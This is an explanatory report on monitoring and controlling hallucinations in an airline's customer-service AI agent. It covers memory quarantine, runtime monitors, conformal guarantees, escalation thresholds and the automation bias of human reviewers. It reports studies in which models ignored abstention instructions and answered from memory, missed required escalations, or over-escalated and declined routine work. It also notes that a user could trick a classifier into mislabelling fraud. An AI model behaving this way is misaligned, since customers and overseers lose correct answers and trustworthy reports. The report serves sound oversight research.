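Expiry dates help with statements that were once true but no longer are. HKU SPACE's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* mentions an agent that kept giving outdated deployment advice because its memory still contained instructions that had been replaced. A refund's status can change within minutes, so the airline should make that entry expire almost immediately, while a customer's seat preference could last for months. AWS's memory service marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, so investigators can see what an agent's memory contained at the time.

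Quarantine limits the damage when a check finds an error late. AWS recommends sending doubtful entries to a queue for human review, labelled with the agent, session, time and source. If a check finds that an agent has hallucinated once, AWS advises flagging everything the agent saved during that session and telling the other agents to discard it. The airline would hold back the refund note, and any correct notes from the same conversation, until someone had checked them. Microsoft similarly advises logging every change to memory and its origin, so that an organisation can undo the change.

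These recommendations are sensible, but they come without test results, so they don't show how much any of the controls reduces the number of false statements.

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, propose rules that monitoring software could enforce while an agent works. An agent may act on a belief only if it can derive the belief from its recorded history, and it must drop the belief once later evidence contradicts it. If a payment system returns "accepted" for a refund at 10:02 and "failed" at 10:05, the agent may no longer act as if the refund went through. But their definition of history can include the agent's memory, so a false note in memory could still justify an action unless the note's label led back to the original record.

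Two logs of the same events can disagree. One log might record a refund when the agent hands the task to a payment agent, and another when the payment completes. If the agent may announce a refund only after it happens, the same announcement could follow that rule according to the first log and break it according to the second. The airline therefore has to define "refunded" before the monitor can apply the rule.

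### Tracing a claim back through several steps

Once a false statement reaches a customer, the airline needs to find out which step introduced it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method for processes in which a model writes intermediate texts, such as summaries of summaries. The method first compares a claim in the final text with the texts the model used to write that final text. A model selects the relevant sentences and judges whether they support the claim. The method then repeats the comparison one step further back until it reaches the original sources or stops finding support.

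In the refund example, a case summary supports the final reply and the memory note supports the summary, but the payment record doesn't support the note. The note is the last text that supports the claim, so by this method the error probably entered when the note was written. The airline can then fix that step instead of rewriting the customer-facing agent's prompt.

Software gives each source sentence an ID and discards any ID that the model makes up, so the evidence trail can't contain an invented quotation. The model may still select the wrong sentences, so the method can continue past a failed comparison in case the missing support is further back. Metropolitansky and Larson tested stopping after one failure and after three in a row, using summaries of 22 books and answers drawn from 1,479 news articles.

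| Stops after | Material | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | Books | 86.5% | 17.2% |
| 1 failure | News | 89.8% | 23.8% |
| 3 failures in a row | Books | 70.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 failures in a row | News | 55.9% | 3.3% |

Stopping early catches more errors but wrongly flags about a fifth of supported claims. When stopping later, the method caught about as many unsupported claims as a direct search of the original sources. The direct search wrongly flagged 16.7% of supported claims for books and 9.5% for news. All these results used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They measure whether the method detected unsupported claims, not whether it identified the right step.

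The airline would have to keep every intermediate text and record which texts each one was made from, which is another reason to label memory entries with their origin. This can take a lot of storage, since one process in the study produced over 100,000 intermediate texts. Metropolitansky and Larson also worked only with documents. For a claim about an agent's own actions, the trail would have to end at a tool receipt or, better, at the payment system's record.

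## When should an agent decline to answer or hand over to a person?

When a check rejects a claim, the airline has four possible responses, and each suits a different kind of failure.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The source has the answer and the draft misreports it | The draft mentions a $25 fee, but the policy has none |
| Partial answer | The source covers part of the question, and that part is safe to read alone | The agent gives the refund terms and adds that it can't confirm when the money will arrive |
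| Abstention | No approved source has the answer, and the question isn't worth a person's time | A customer asks for a good hotel near the airport |
| Escalation | A person has information or authority that the agent lacks | A customer asks for an exception after a death in the family |

An engineer writing on freeCodeCamp describes a support agent built in 24 hours for a competition. It answered from documentation, declined harmless off-topic questions with a fixed text, and escalated the rest to staff. Without the fixed text, every question about the weather would also have gone to staff. But if one request in a ticket was risky, the agent escalated the whole ticket, so a customer with four routine questions and one sensitive one got no answers from the agent. The engineer now recommends splitting such tickets and handling each request separately.

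An agent that declines to answer should tell the customer why. In *PassiveQA* (2026), software chooses the reason before a model writes the refusal. The reason may be that the sources don't cover the topic, or that they cover it but lack the detail needed. A customer who is told the topic isn't covered can look elsewhere, and one who is told the detail is missing knows that rephrasing the question won't help.

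### Triggers based on topic and on a score

An agent should hand some questions to a person however good its draft answer looks. The competition agent escalated every report of a lost or stolen card, along with suspected fraud and requests to delete personal data. A customer whose card has been stolen needs someone to block it quickly, and an outdated phone number would delay that.

A score trigger depends on how doubtful the particular answer is. The same agent escalated a ticket if the best search result for it scored below 0.30. The engineer chose that threshold from a gap in a plot of ten labelled tickets, and admits that with fifty tickets it might have been 0.42.

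Topic triggers can fail too, because software can misidentify the topic. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, used lists of word patterns to detect medical warning signs. One pattern for a numb arm matched the letters inside "pharmacy, lot number". In a separate test, the patterns missed all 30 paraphrases, which the researchers had written to avoid the trigger words, so the result doesn't show how often real patients would be missed.

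A language model handles paraphrase better, but a user might get it to label a fraud report as a routine question. The freeCodeCamp design limits this risk by using one step to label the ticket and ordinary code to act on the label. Any doubt about the label leads to escalation.

### What an error costs and what a review costs

For a score trigger, the airline needs a threshold, and it can derive one from costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, L the loss if a customer relies on a false claim, c the cost of a review, and r the share of errors that reviewers catch. The expected costs are

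send: pL

escalate: c + p(1 − r)L

The second line includes the errors that reviewers miss. Escalating is cheaper when c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to

p > c / (rL)

If a review costs $6 and an error costs $600, reviewing an answer is worth the cost when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, assuming reviewers catch every error. If they catch 70%, the threshold rises to about 1.4%, because each review prevents less harm. Both catch rates are hypothetical.

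The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct claim and that c includes the cost of making the customer wait. It also shows why the airline's rule doesn't block ordinary claims. With r = 0.7, a review costs more than it can save whenever an error would cost less than $8.57. For a loss of $60,000, the threshold is about 0.014%. Nobody can measure such a small probability for a single answer, so a topic trigger is more practical.

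DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for perfect reviewers. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimate of p, in either direction, raises the expected cost. If the airline's agent estimates p two percentage points too low, it will send claims with up to a 3.4% chance of being false. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the cost comparison during a task. The agent keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success and hands over as soon as continuing would cost more than deferring.

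A threshold of 1.4% is hard to meet. In the repair study described earlier, 11% of the answers that passed the first check still contained something unsupported. If a quarter of those answers were also false, the average risk would be about 2.8%, twice the threshold. Unless the airline could tell the safer answers from the riskier ones, it would have to review every answer.

### Can a model's stated confidence supply the probability?

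The simplest way to get p is to have the model output its confidence in the claim. The cost rule then works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the claims to which it assigns 98% confidence turn out to be false.

Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

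ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and n the total. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports these results, among others:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 |

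The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and a human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models. Even the best model's average gap is nearly five times the airline's 1.4% threshold.

The highest confidence band matters most when deciding which answers to send without review. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers fell in that band. On questions with clean evidence, its 123 answers in the band had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. If every answer with a stated confidence above 90% had been sent, about one in six of those sent would have been wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

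Results also vary with the task. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a gap of only 0.8 points for GPT-5.2 at its highest confidence level, compared with 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 3.1. According to the paper, high stated confidence is an unsafe basis for a threshold for most of the models tested. GPT-5.2's result is encouraging, but an airline couldn't assume the gap would be as small for refund questions.

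Stated confidence can be inaccurate as a probability and still help to rank answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry, then asked it to try 87 of them. Its estimates ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The airline can use such a score if, instead of treating it as a probability, it measures how often answers with each score are false.

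### Error against the share of questions answered

Suppose people who know the refund policy label 1,000 of the agent's past claims, and the airline sorts the claims from most to least confident. The numbers are invented.

| Claims sent without review | False among all claims sent | False among those just added |
|---|---|---|
| The top 500 | 5 (1.0%) | 5 of 500 (1.0%) |
| The top 800 | 24 (3.0%) | 19 of 300 (6.3%) |
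| All 1,000 | 80 (8.0%) | 56 of 200 (28.0%) |

The first two columns show how the error rate changes with coverage, the share of claims the agent sends without review. With a useful score, the error rate falls as coverage falls. If the score carried no information, the error rate would stay at 8% however few claims the agent sent.

The cost rule applies to the last column. The top 800 claims have an average error rate of 3%, but 300 of them have an error rate of 6.3%. Reviewing one of those 300 costs $6 and saves about $27 on average. At a threshold of 1.4%, the airline should send the top 500 and review the rest.

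### Conformal methods

Choosing a threshold from past cases leaves some doubt about new ones. Conformal methods choose it in a way that guarantees an average error rate, under stated conditions. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied them to the claims in a model's answers:

1. People label the claims in n past answers, the calibration set, as supported or not.
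2. Software scores every claim. The best score in the paper counted how many of five fresh answers to the same question contained the claim.
3. For each past answer, software finds the lowest cut-off that removes every unsupported claim.
4. It sorts the n cut-offs and picks the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up. Here α is the error rate that the organisation accepts.
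5. In a new answer, it deletes every claim below that cut-off.

With 99 past answers and α = 5%, k is 95. A new answer has a cut-off of its own, which nobody knows. If the new question resembles the old ones, that cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the others. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no higher than the chosen one, in which case all the remaining claims are supported:

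P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α

The argument works for any model and any score. A poor score only means that more correct claims are lost.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three sets. For biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without an unsupported claim from roughly a quarter to 80%. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, the method removed his birth date and an award nomination but kept the claims about his career. For ordinary search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. The method doesn't depend on GPT-4, which is long out of date.

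The guarantee covers an average over many questions and many possible calibration sets, so it gives no assurance about any single answer. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, the share of fully supported answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An organisation with one small calibration set could easily end up well below its target. A target error rate (α) of 1% requires at least 99 labelled answers, since α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1) with n labelled answers.

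Whether a claim counts as "supported" also depends on the labels. If the airline's staff label claims against an outdated version 7, the guarantee covers only agreement with version 7. Deleting claims is safe only if each remaining claim keeps its conditions.

### Tests on systems that use retrieval

When filtering removes every claim from an answer, the answer still counts as a success, because it contains nothing unsupported. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested two older models on three question sets, using systems that searched up to three times per question, with each search building on the last. Without filtering, 56–76% of answers were fully supported. With filtering set to a 95% target, the figure rose to 96–97%, counting empty answers, but only 10–51% of answers still contained any claims.

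Results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the sets show the difference between a useful score and a poor one.

| Target | TriviaQA: answers not empty | TriviaQA: fully supported among these | Natural Questions: answers not empty | Natural Questions: fully supported among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.6% | 80.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 90% | 78.0% | 89.5% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 48.4% | 95.1% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

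As the target rose, the remaining answers became more reliable on TriviaQA but hardly improved on Natural Questions, where the system met its target mostly by returning nothing. A user who got an answer under the "95%" setting had a 28% chance of seeing an unsupported claim.

The test probably understates how well the method can work, for two reasons. The score was based on embedding similarity, which is a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim. Each calibration set also had only 30 questions, so at the 95% target the single most difficult question sets the cut-off for all the others. Separately, the labels came from the same model that wrote the answers, which may bias the results in either direction.

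In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small entailment classifier scored claims as well as or better than large models asked for their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation. But at high factuality targets, filtering with any of the scores they tested left few correct claims. They recommend also measuring how many answers still contain enough correct information to settle the question.

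Chen and colleagues also tested the guarantee's main condition, that new cases resemble the calibration cases. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, reliability could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored the target reliability but left many more answers empty. A new model or policy version could break the airline's guarantee in the same way, so the airline would need a new calibration set after either change.

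### A guarantee that weakens when something goes wrong

A guarantee can also fail while the system stays the same. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, applied a conformal check to agents that run a simulated power grid. One agent forecasts demand, one estimates voltages, and one decides how to use batteries and wind farms. The check gives each numerical claim a suspicion score and compares it with the scores of n correct claims from earlier days:

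p-value = (1 + number of earlier scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

It flags a claim if this value is 5% or less, so it should wrongly flag about 5% of correct claims.

| Correct claims tested | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Made when the researchers had planted no errors | 5.07% |
| All correct claims | 7.42% |
| Made in the same step as a false claim | 16.74% |

The rate more than triples in the last row because the claims depend on each other. A false demand forecast conflicts with a correct voltage estimate, so both look suspicious. The guarantee requires correct claims to resemble the calibration claims, and correct claims made alongside a false one no longer do. In the airline's case, a wrong booking date could make a correct refund amount look wrong.

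An average can also hide large differences between kinds of claim. With one threshold for all claims, the overall rate was exactly 5%, but the rates for the six kinds ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. Separate thresholds narrowed the range to 4.8–7.7%. The airline could calibrate claims about deadlines separately from claims about payments, though it would need enough labelled examples of each.

These percentages come from simulated voltage data, so they don't carry over to text. The reason the guarantee weakened still applies, because claims in one message often rest on the same facts. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. Most messages that repeated old but consistent data went undetected, much as an outdated refund policy would.

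### Do agents escalate when told to?

An organisation might skip the statistics and instruct the agent to escalate when unsure. In a test by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, eight models each predicted an outcome, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. Each model also received a hint about how accurate such predictions were, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit score had been approved.

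The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the larger of two Qwen3.5 models and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

They then told two models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, so the correct choice was to escalate whenever accuracy was below 75%. The table gives the share of correct choices.

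| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Extra training on worked examples raised Qwen's score to almost 100%. But the hint supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to compare two numbers, which ordinary code can do without training. Without the hint, the trained model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. Training on the rule doesn't teach a model to estimate the probability, which is the difficult part.

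In the healthcare study, Zheng and colleagues gave five small open-weight models simulated cases, such as a request for a repeat prescription followed by a message describing alarming symptoms. The models could answer, ask a question, abstain or escalate. Their instructions listed the warning signs to check and stated that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The models still missed 32–97% of the required escalations. The strongest model was right in 97% of the straightforward cases but missed 32% of the escalations, usually because it asked a question instead. A policy tuned to use only the models' stated confidence did not help, because it changed none of the decisions.

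Adding the word-pattern triggers reduced missed escalations to 12–24%, but the system also escalated 7–17% of the cases that didn't require it. One author wrote the reference decisions, no clinician reviewed them, and all the models were small, so these rates don't describe the best current systems. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports better results for a customer-service agent that sorts and routes requests. In its developers' own tests, over 90% of the agent's hand-overs were correct, and it made over 90% of those it should have made.

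Stronger models aren't necessarily better at abstaining. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested whether agents abstain when the search tool reports that the evidence is insufficient. A soft warning led to abstention on 29.2% of unanswerable questions, an explanation on 83.7% (the average for Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B, the two agents that generally complied) and a direct instruction on 92.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, complied no more than Sonnet 5.5. Both often answered from memory, and were right without any supporting passage on 39% of the unanswerable questions. A grounding requirement forbids such answers, even if a user may welcome them. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that stronger reasoning models weren't consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

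Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether an agent abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident statement in an earlier assistant turn reduced abstention when the evidence was inconclusive, by 31.9 percentage points for a Gemma model and 6.7 points for gpt-oss. An agent that has already promised a refund may therefore be less likely to admit that it can't confirm one. This is another reason to put the decision in the gateway, where the same score and topic always produce the same result.

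### The cost of declining too often

An agent makes no false claims when it withholds an answer, but having a person review the claim instead can cost more than the errors would. If a claim has a 0.5% chance of being false and an error costs $600, the expected loss is $3, which is less than the $6 cost of a review. At 10,000 such claims a day, the airline would spend $60,000 on reviews to prevent at most $30,000 in expected losses. The refunds desk would also have less time for customers who need a person.

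Declining can also harm the people who ask. The clinical assistant built for Zanzibar may tell a nurse to "see a doctor" when that nurse is the only professional available. A passenger who gets no answer about a refund may guess, or ask a general chatbot that doesn't have the policy. The refunds desk can estimate this harm by checking a sample of declined questions against the approved sources, as it does for escalated ones.

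## Do people catch the false claims that are escalated to them?

A reviewer at the airline's refunds desk can release a false claim or reject a correct one, so an organisation has to measure its reviewers' error rates too. The cost rule for escalation used hypothetical values for the share of errors that reviewers catch. In experiments, reviewers have caught from about 20% to just over 80% of errors, depending on the kind of error and what they were shown.

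Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the output. For example, a reviewer might look at the 24-hour deadline in the refund policy and still release a draft that gives 48 hours.

### Passages, explanations and full documents

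*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) tested which aids help people spot wrong answers. Each of 162 members of the public received 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible errors planted by the researchers. Each participant had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or a language model's explanation. The researchers prompted the model to justify the answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong.

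| Aid | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, A the accuracy and R the share that participants accepted, then

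share of wrong answers caught = 1/2 + (A − R) / 2w

For explanations, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 41%.

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, but people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because most of the answers were correct. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the last two columns stayed the same, reviewers with explanations would be 95% accurate despite missing three errors in five, and those with paragraphs would be 84% accurate. Reviewers with explanations also wouldn't notice a problem, since participants were about equally confident with every aid.

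For short facts such as a location, the aid did not clearly affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. Three paragraphs may omit something a summary depends on, which is another reason to show reviewers the whole refund policy if it is short.

The participants weren't professionals, and the explanations were mostly arguments for the answer. A failed grounding check counts against a claim, so a reviewer who trusts the check too much would probably reject correct claims. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

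### Errors that require judgment

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, describes a larger experiment. Researchers asked 2,784 people to check suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand and labelled them as AI output. After three opening tables, each participant saw seven more, four of them with a wrong suggestion.

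Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A $25 fee that the policy doesn't mention is like the easier errors, but a refund promise that omits the seven-day condition is like the harder ones, so a reviewer may miss it even when the policy is displayed.

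Beck and colleagues also varied the task at random. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for those who only had to click). Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong made a difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but also rejected more correct suggestions.

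Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

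Other research on experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others paid online participants to make judgments in which they had no stake. Refunds staff may therefore do better than the people in the two large experiments. A refund policy is also less ambiguous than a mammogram. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so the airline would have to test its own staff before assuming they aren't prone to automation bias.

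### Can customers act as a further check?

If a reviewer releases a false claim, only the customer is left to question it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to this situation. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured doubt directly.

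Cited sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers by making checking easier, while explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task.

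Direct evidence on systems that answer for an organisation is rare, so it remains unclear how much a company's name makes people less likely to question a claim. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule and Moffatt still relied on the chatbot's wrong answer, so a link isn't always enough. An airline should cite its policy in each answer but shouldn't count on customers to catch errors that its reviewers miss.

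### Errors that got past professional review

Scientific papers offer a test outside the laboratory, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) documents invented references in papers that had passed peer review at leading conferences. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports at least 100 such references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, where at least three reviewers read each submission. One of these references listed "John Doe and Jane Smith" as authors.

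The share of papers with invalid or fabricated citations is small but rising. According to Tay, *GhostCite* found such citations in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences, with a sharp increase in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

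These figures don't give a catch rate, because nobody recorded how many invented references reviewers spotted in papers they rejected. Reviewers also concentrate on a paper's methods and results, and may never look up its references. A refunds desk should therefore use software for checks that software can do, such as whether a booking number exists. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another AI conference, has hired a company to screen submissions for invented references during review. People still need to check the results of such screening, because in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, most of the suspicious references turned out to be real works with mismatched details.

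Courts have missed invented references too. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a case in the US state of Georgia in which a lawyer's filing relied on non-existent precedents. The trial court repeated them in its order, which an appeal court later set aside.

The closest parallel to a refunds desk is a clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. But an edit may only shorten a draft or change its tone, so the edit rate doesn't show how many false claims clinicians caught. None of the studies described here reports how often a service desk rejects or corrects an AI draft because of a factual error. The airline can collect this figure itself by having reviewers record a reason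 for every change, with "factual error" as a separate option.

### Long queues and rare errors

Most escalated drafts may contain no error. If 3% of answers contained a hallucination, the detector in the repair study would flag 24 bad answers and 97 good ones per thousand. A reviewer who released every flagged answer would be right four times out of five, and each false alarm gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next draft. Naito also cites research in which people doing visual searches disproportionately missed rare targets, so a more accurate agent's errors may be harder for people to find.

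Time pressure adds to the problem. Naito describes a desk's load as V × L, where V is the number of cases and L the work per case, and argues that review stops being real once the load exceeds the desk's capacity. Suppose the airline's agent writes 10,000 answers a day, so that the detector escalates 1,210 of them, and the desk has 12 hours of reviewing time. The times from the experiment by Irons and colleagues give a rough idea of the load:

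| Aid | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|
| Full article | 15.4 |
| Three paragraphs | 11.1 |
| Explanation | 8.5 |

If reviewers were given the full document, the backlog would grow by 3.4 hours a day, reaching 17 hours after five days. A manager who looked only at the backlog would choose to give reviewers explanations, but people missed the most errors with that aid. Real cases would take longer, because the reviewer also has to identify the problem and write a reply.

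Reviewers who fall behind may keep up their numbers by reading less. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI system's first suggestion when they had less time to decide. In their own study, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, but after they adjusted for other factors, people who took longer caught more errors.

An ordinary sample of cases contains too few defects for the airline to detect this decline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with 20 defects in 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defects would give a far better estimate, though the overall error rate would then have to be reweighted to match the real mix of cases. The airline can get enough defects by planting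 drafts with known errors in the queue, but software must stop those drafts from reaching customers if a reviewer releases them.

### What the reviewer should see, and when

For high-impact claims, the evidence suggests that the refunds desk's screen should work in this order:

1. The screen opens with the customer's question, the booking or payment record, and the whole policy with the likely passage highlighted. The policy's version number and the dates on which it applies appear beside the text.
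2. The reviewer selects an answer: refundable, not refundable, or not settled by the policy. A short checklist asks about each condition separately.
3. The screen then shows the agent's draft with the failed claim marked.
4. The reviewer releases, corrects or withholds the draft. Withholding takes one click, and the reviewer can write the replacement afterwards.
5. Only then does the screen show the check's explanation, which the reviewer can use to reconsider.

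The screen includes a checklist because people in the experiment by Beck and colleagues missed most errors that depended on applying a rule. One-click rejection should lead reviewers to miss fewer errors but wrongly reject more claims. The screen delays the explanation based on the results of Irons and colleagues. They didn't test different orders, so the airline should use planted errors to compare this screen with a simpler one.

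If reviewers record their own answer before they see the draft, the airline can also measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, counts a case as automation bias if the pathologist's own estimate was right, the AI's prediction was wrong, and the pathologist's final answer was wrong. The airline can similarly count the cases in which a reviewer first chose the correct answer and then released a false draft.

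Irons and colleagues suggest testing arguments for and against a claim as a possible alternative to a one-sided explanation. Earlier results are modest. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), evidence on both sides didn't markedly change how participants reasoned, and only 62.6% of them looked at both sides in every round. A brief note about the agent's known faults, such as "often omits the seven-day condition", may be more useful, since descriptions of this kind improved error detection in the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

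A careful reviewer can still lack the power to act on what they find. Jarmak warns that a system may record a rejection and carry on anyway, so the airline's gateway has to hold the message until the reviewer releases it. Reviewers also need the authority to grant exceptions, or direct access to someone who has it. If a policy is ambiguous, they need a way to send the question to the policy's owner.

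The time reviewers need depends on the cases. Naito recommends plotting daily workload against errors for each type of task and keeping the workload below the point where errors start to rise. A target for cases closed per hour would instead push staff to handle more cases. If the airline sets any target, it should be based on how many planted errors reviewers catch and how many correct claims they reject.

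### Limiting the flow instead of judging the content

A more radical view is that people can't judge AI output reliably where errors are very harmful, so organisations should control something other than its content. Naito makes one version of this argument for patent offices, courts and journals. AI lets applicants submit more and longer documents, while the number of trained reviewers grows slowly. If the load grows by a fixed percentage a year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. More accurate AI doesn't solve this, because reviewers still have to work out what each document is and act on it. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

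Naito's proposal limits how much reaches reviewers without judging whether any of it is true. Software gives each submission a score from features it can count:

S = Π max(1, xᵢ)^wᵢ

Here xᵢ is a feature, such as the number of pages, divided by its median in past submissions, and wᵢ is its weight. With all weights at 1, a patent application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ordinary submissions score 1 and go straight into the queue, up to a limit per person. Applicants whose submissions score above a threshold must spend extra time, for instance by waiting for hours at an office that checks identity. A separate cap limits the total hours reviewers spend on submissions in each period, and unfinished submissions wait for the next one.

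In Naito's simulations, combining the score with a limit on submissions delayed overload longer than extra investment in review alone did in 91.2% of runs, and the median gain was three years. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to evade the score within about six years. The design has never been tried, and Naito calls its central inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. Waiting at an office would burden disabled and remote applicants most, so it is meant only to show that the requirements can be met.

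The current version of the proposal is meant to complement human review by keeping the load small enough for people to judge content properly. It is designed for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, and Naito acknowledges that better supervision may be enough where a fixed group, such as a hospital's doctors, produces the output. The airline falls somewhere between these cases because anyone can write to it, but it runs the agent, chooses the threshold for escalation, and can shorten the queue by adding missing answers to the policy.

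The cap on review time is worth adopting anyway. When the desk's 12 hours are used up, the remaining cases should wait until the next day instead of getting a quick glance. The airline has to tell those customers about the delay. They won't miss the refund deadline because of it, since the airline dates a refund request from the customer's first message. Cases that can't wait, such as one about a flight that leaves that night, need a separate queue.

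An organisation could go further than Naito and replace content review with limits on what an output can trigger. The airline could prevent its agent from paying any refund above £100. That would cap the loss from a mistaken payment even if every reviewer missed the error. But a payment limit can't stop a customer from believing a false refund deadline and cancelling too late, so the airline has to find that error before the message goes out.

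## What do passed checks show about an agent's factual reliability?

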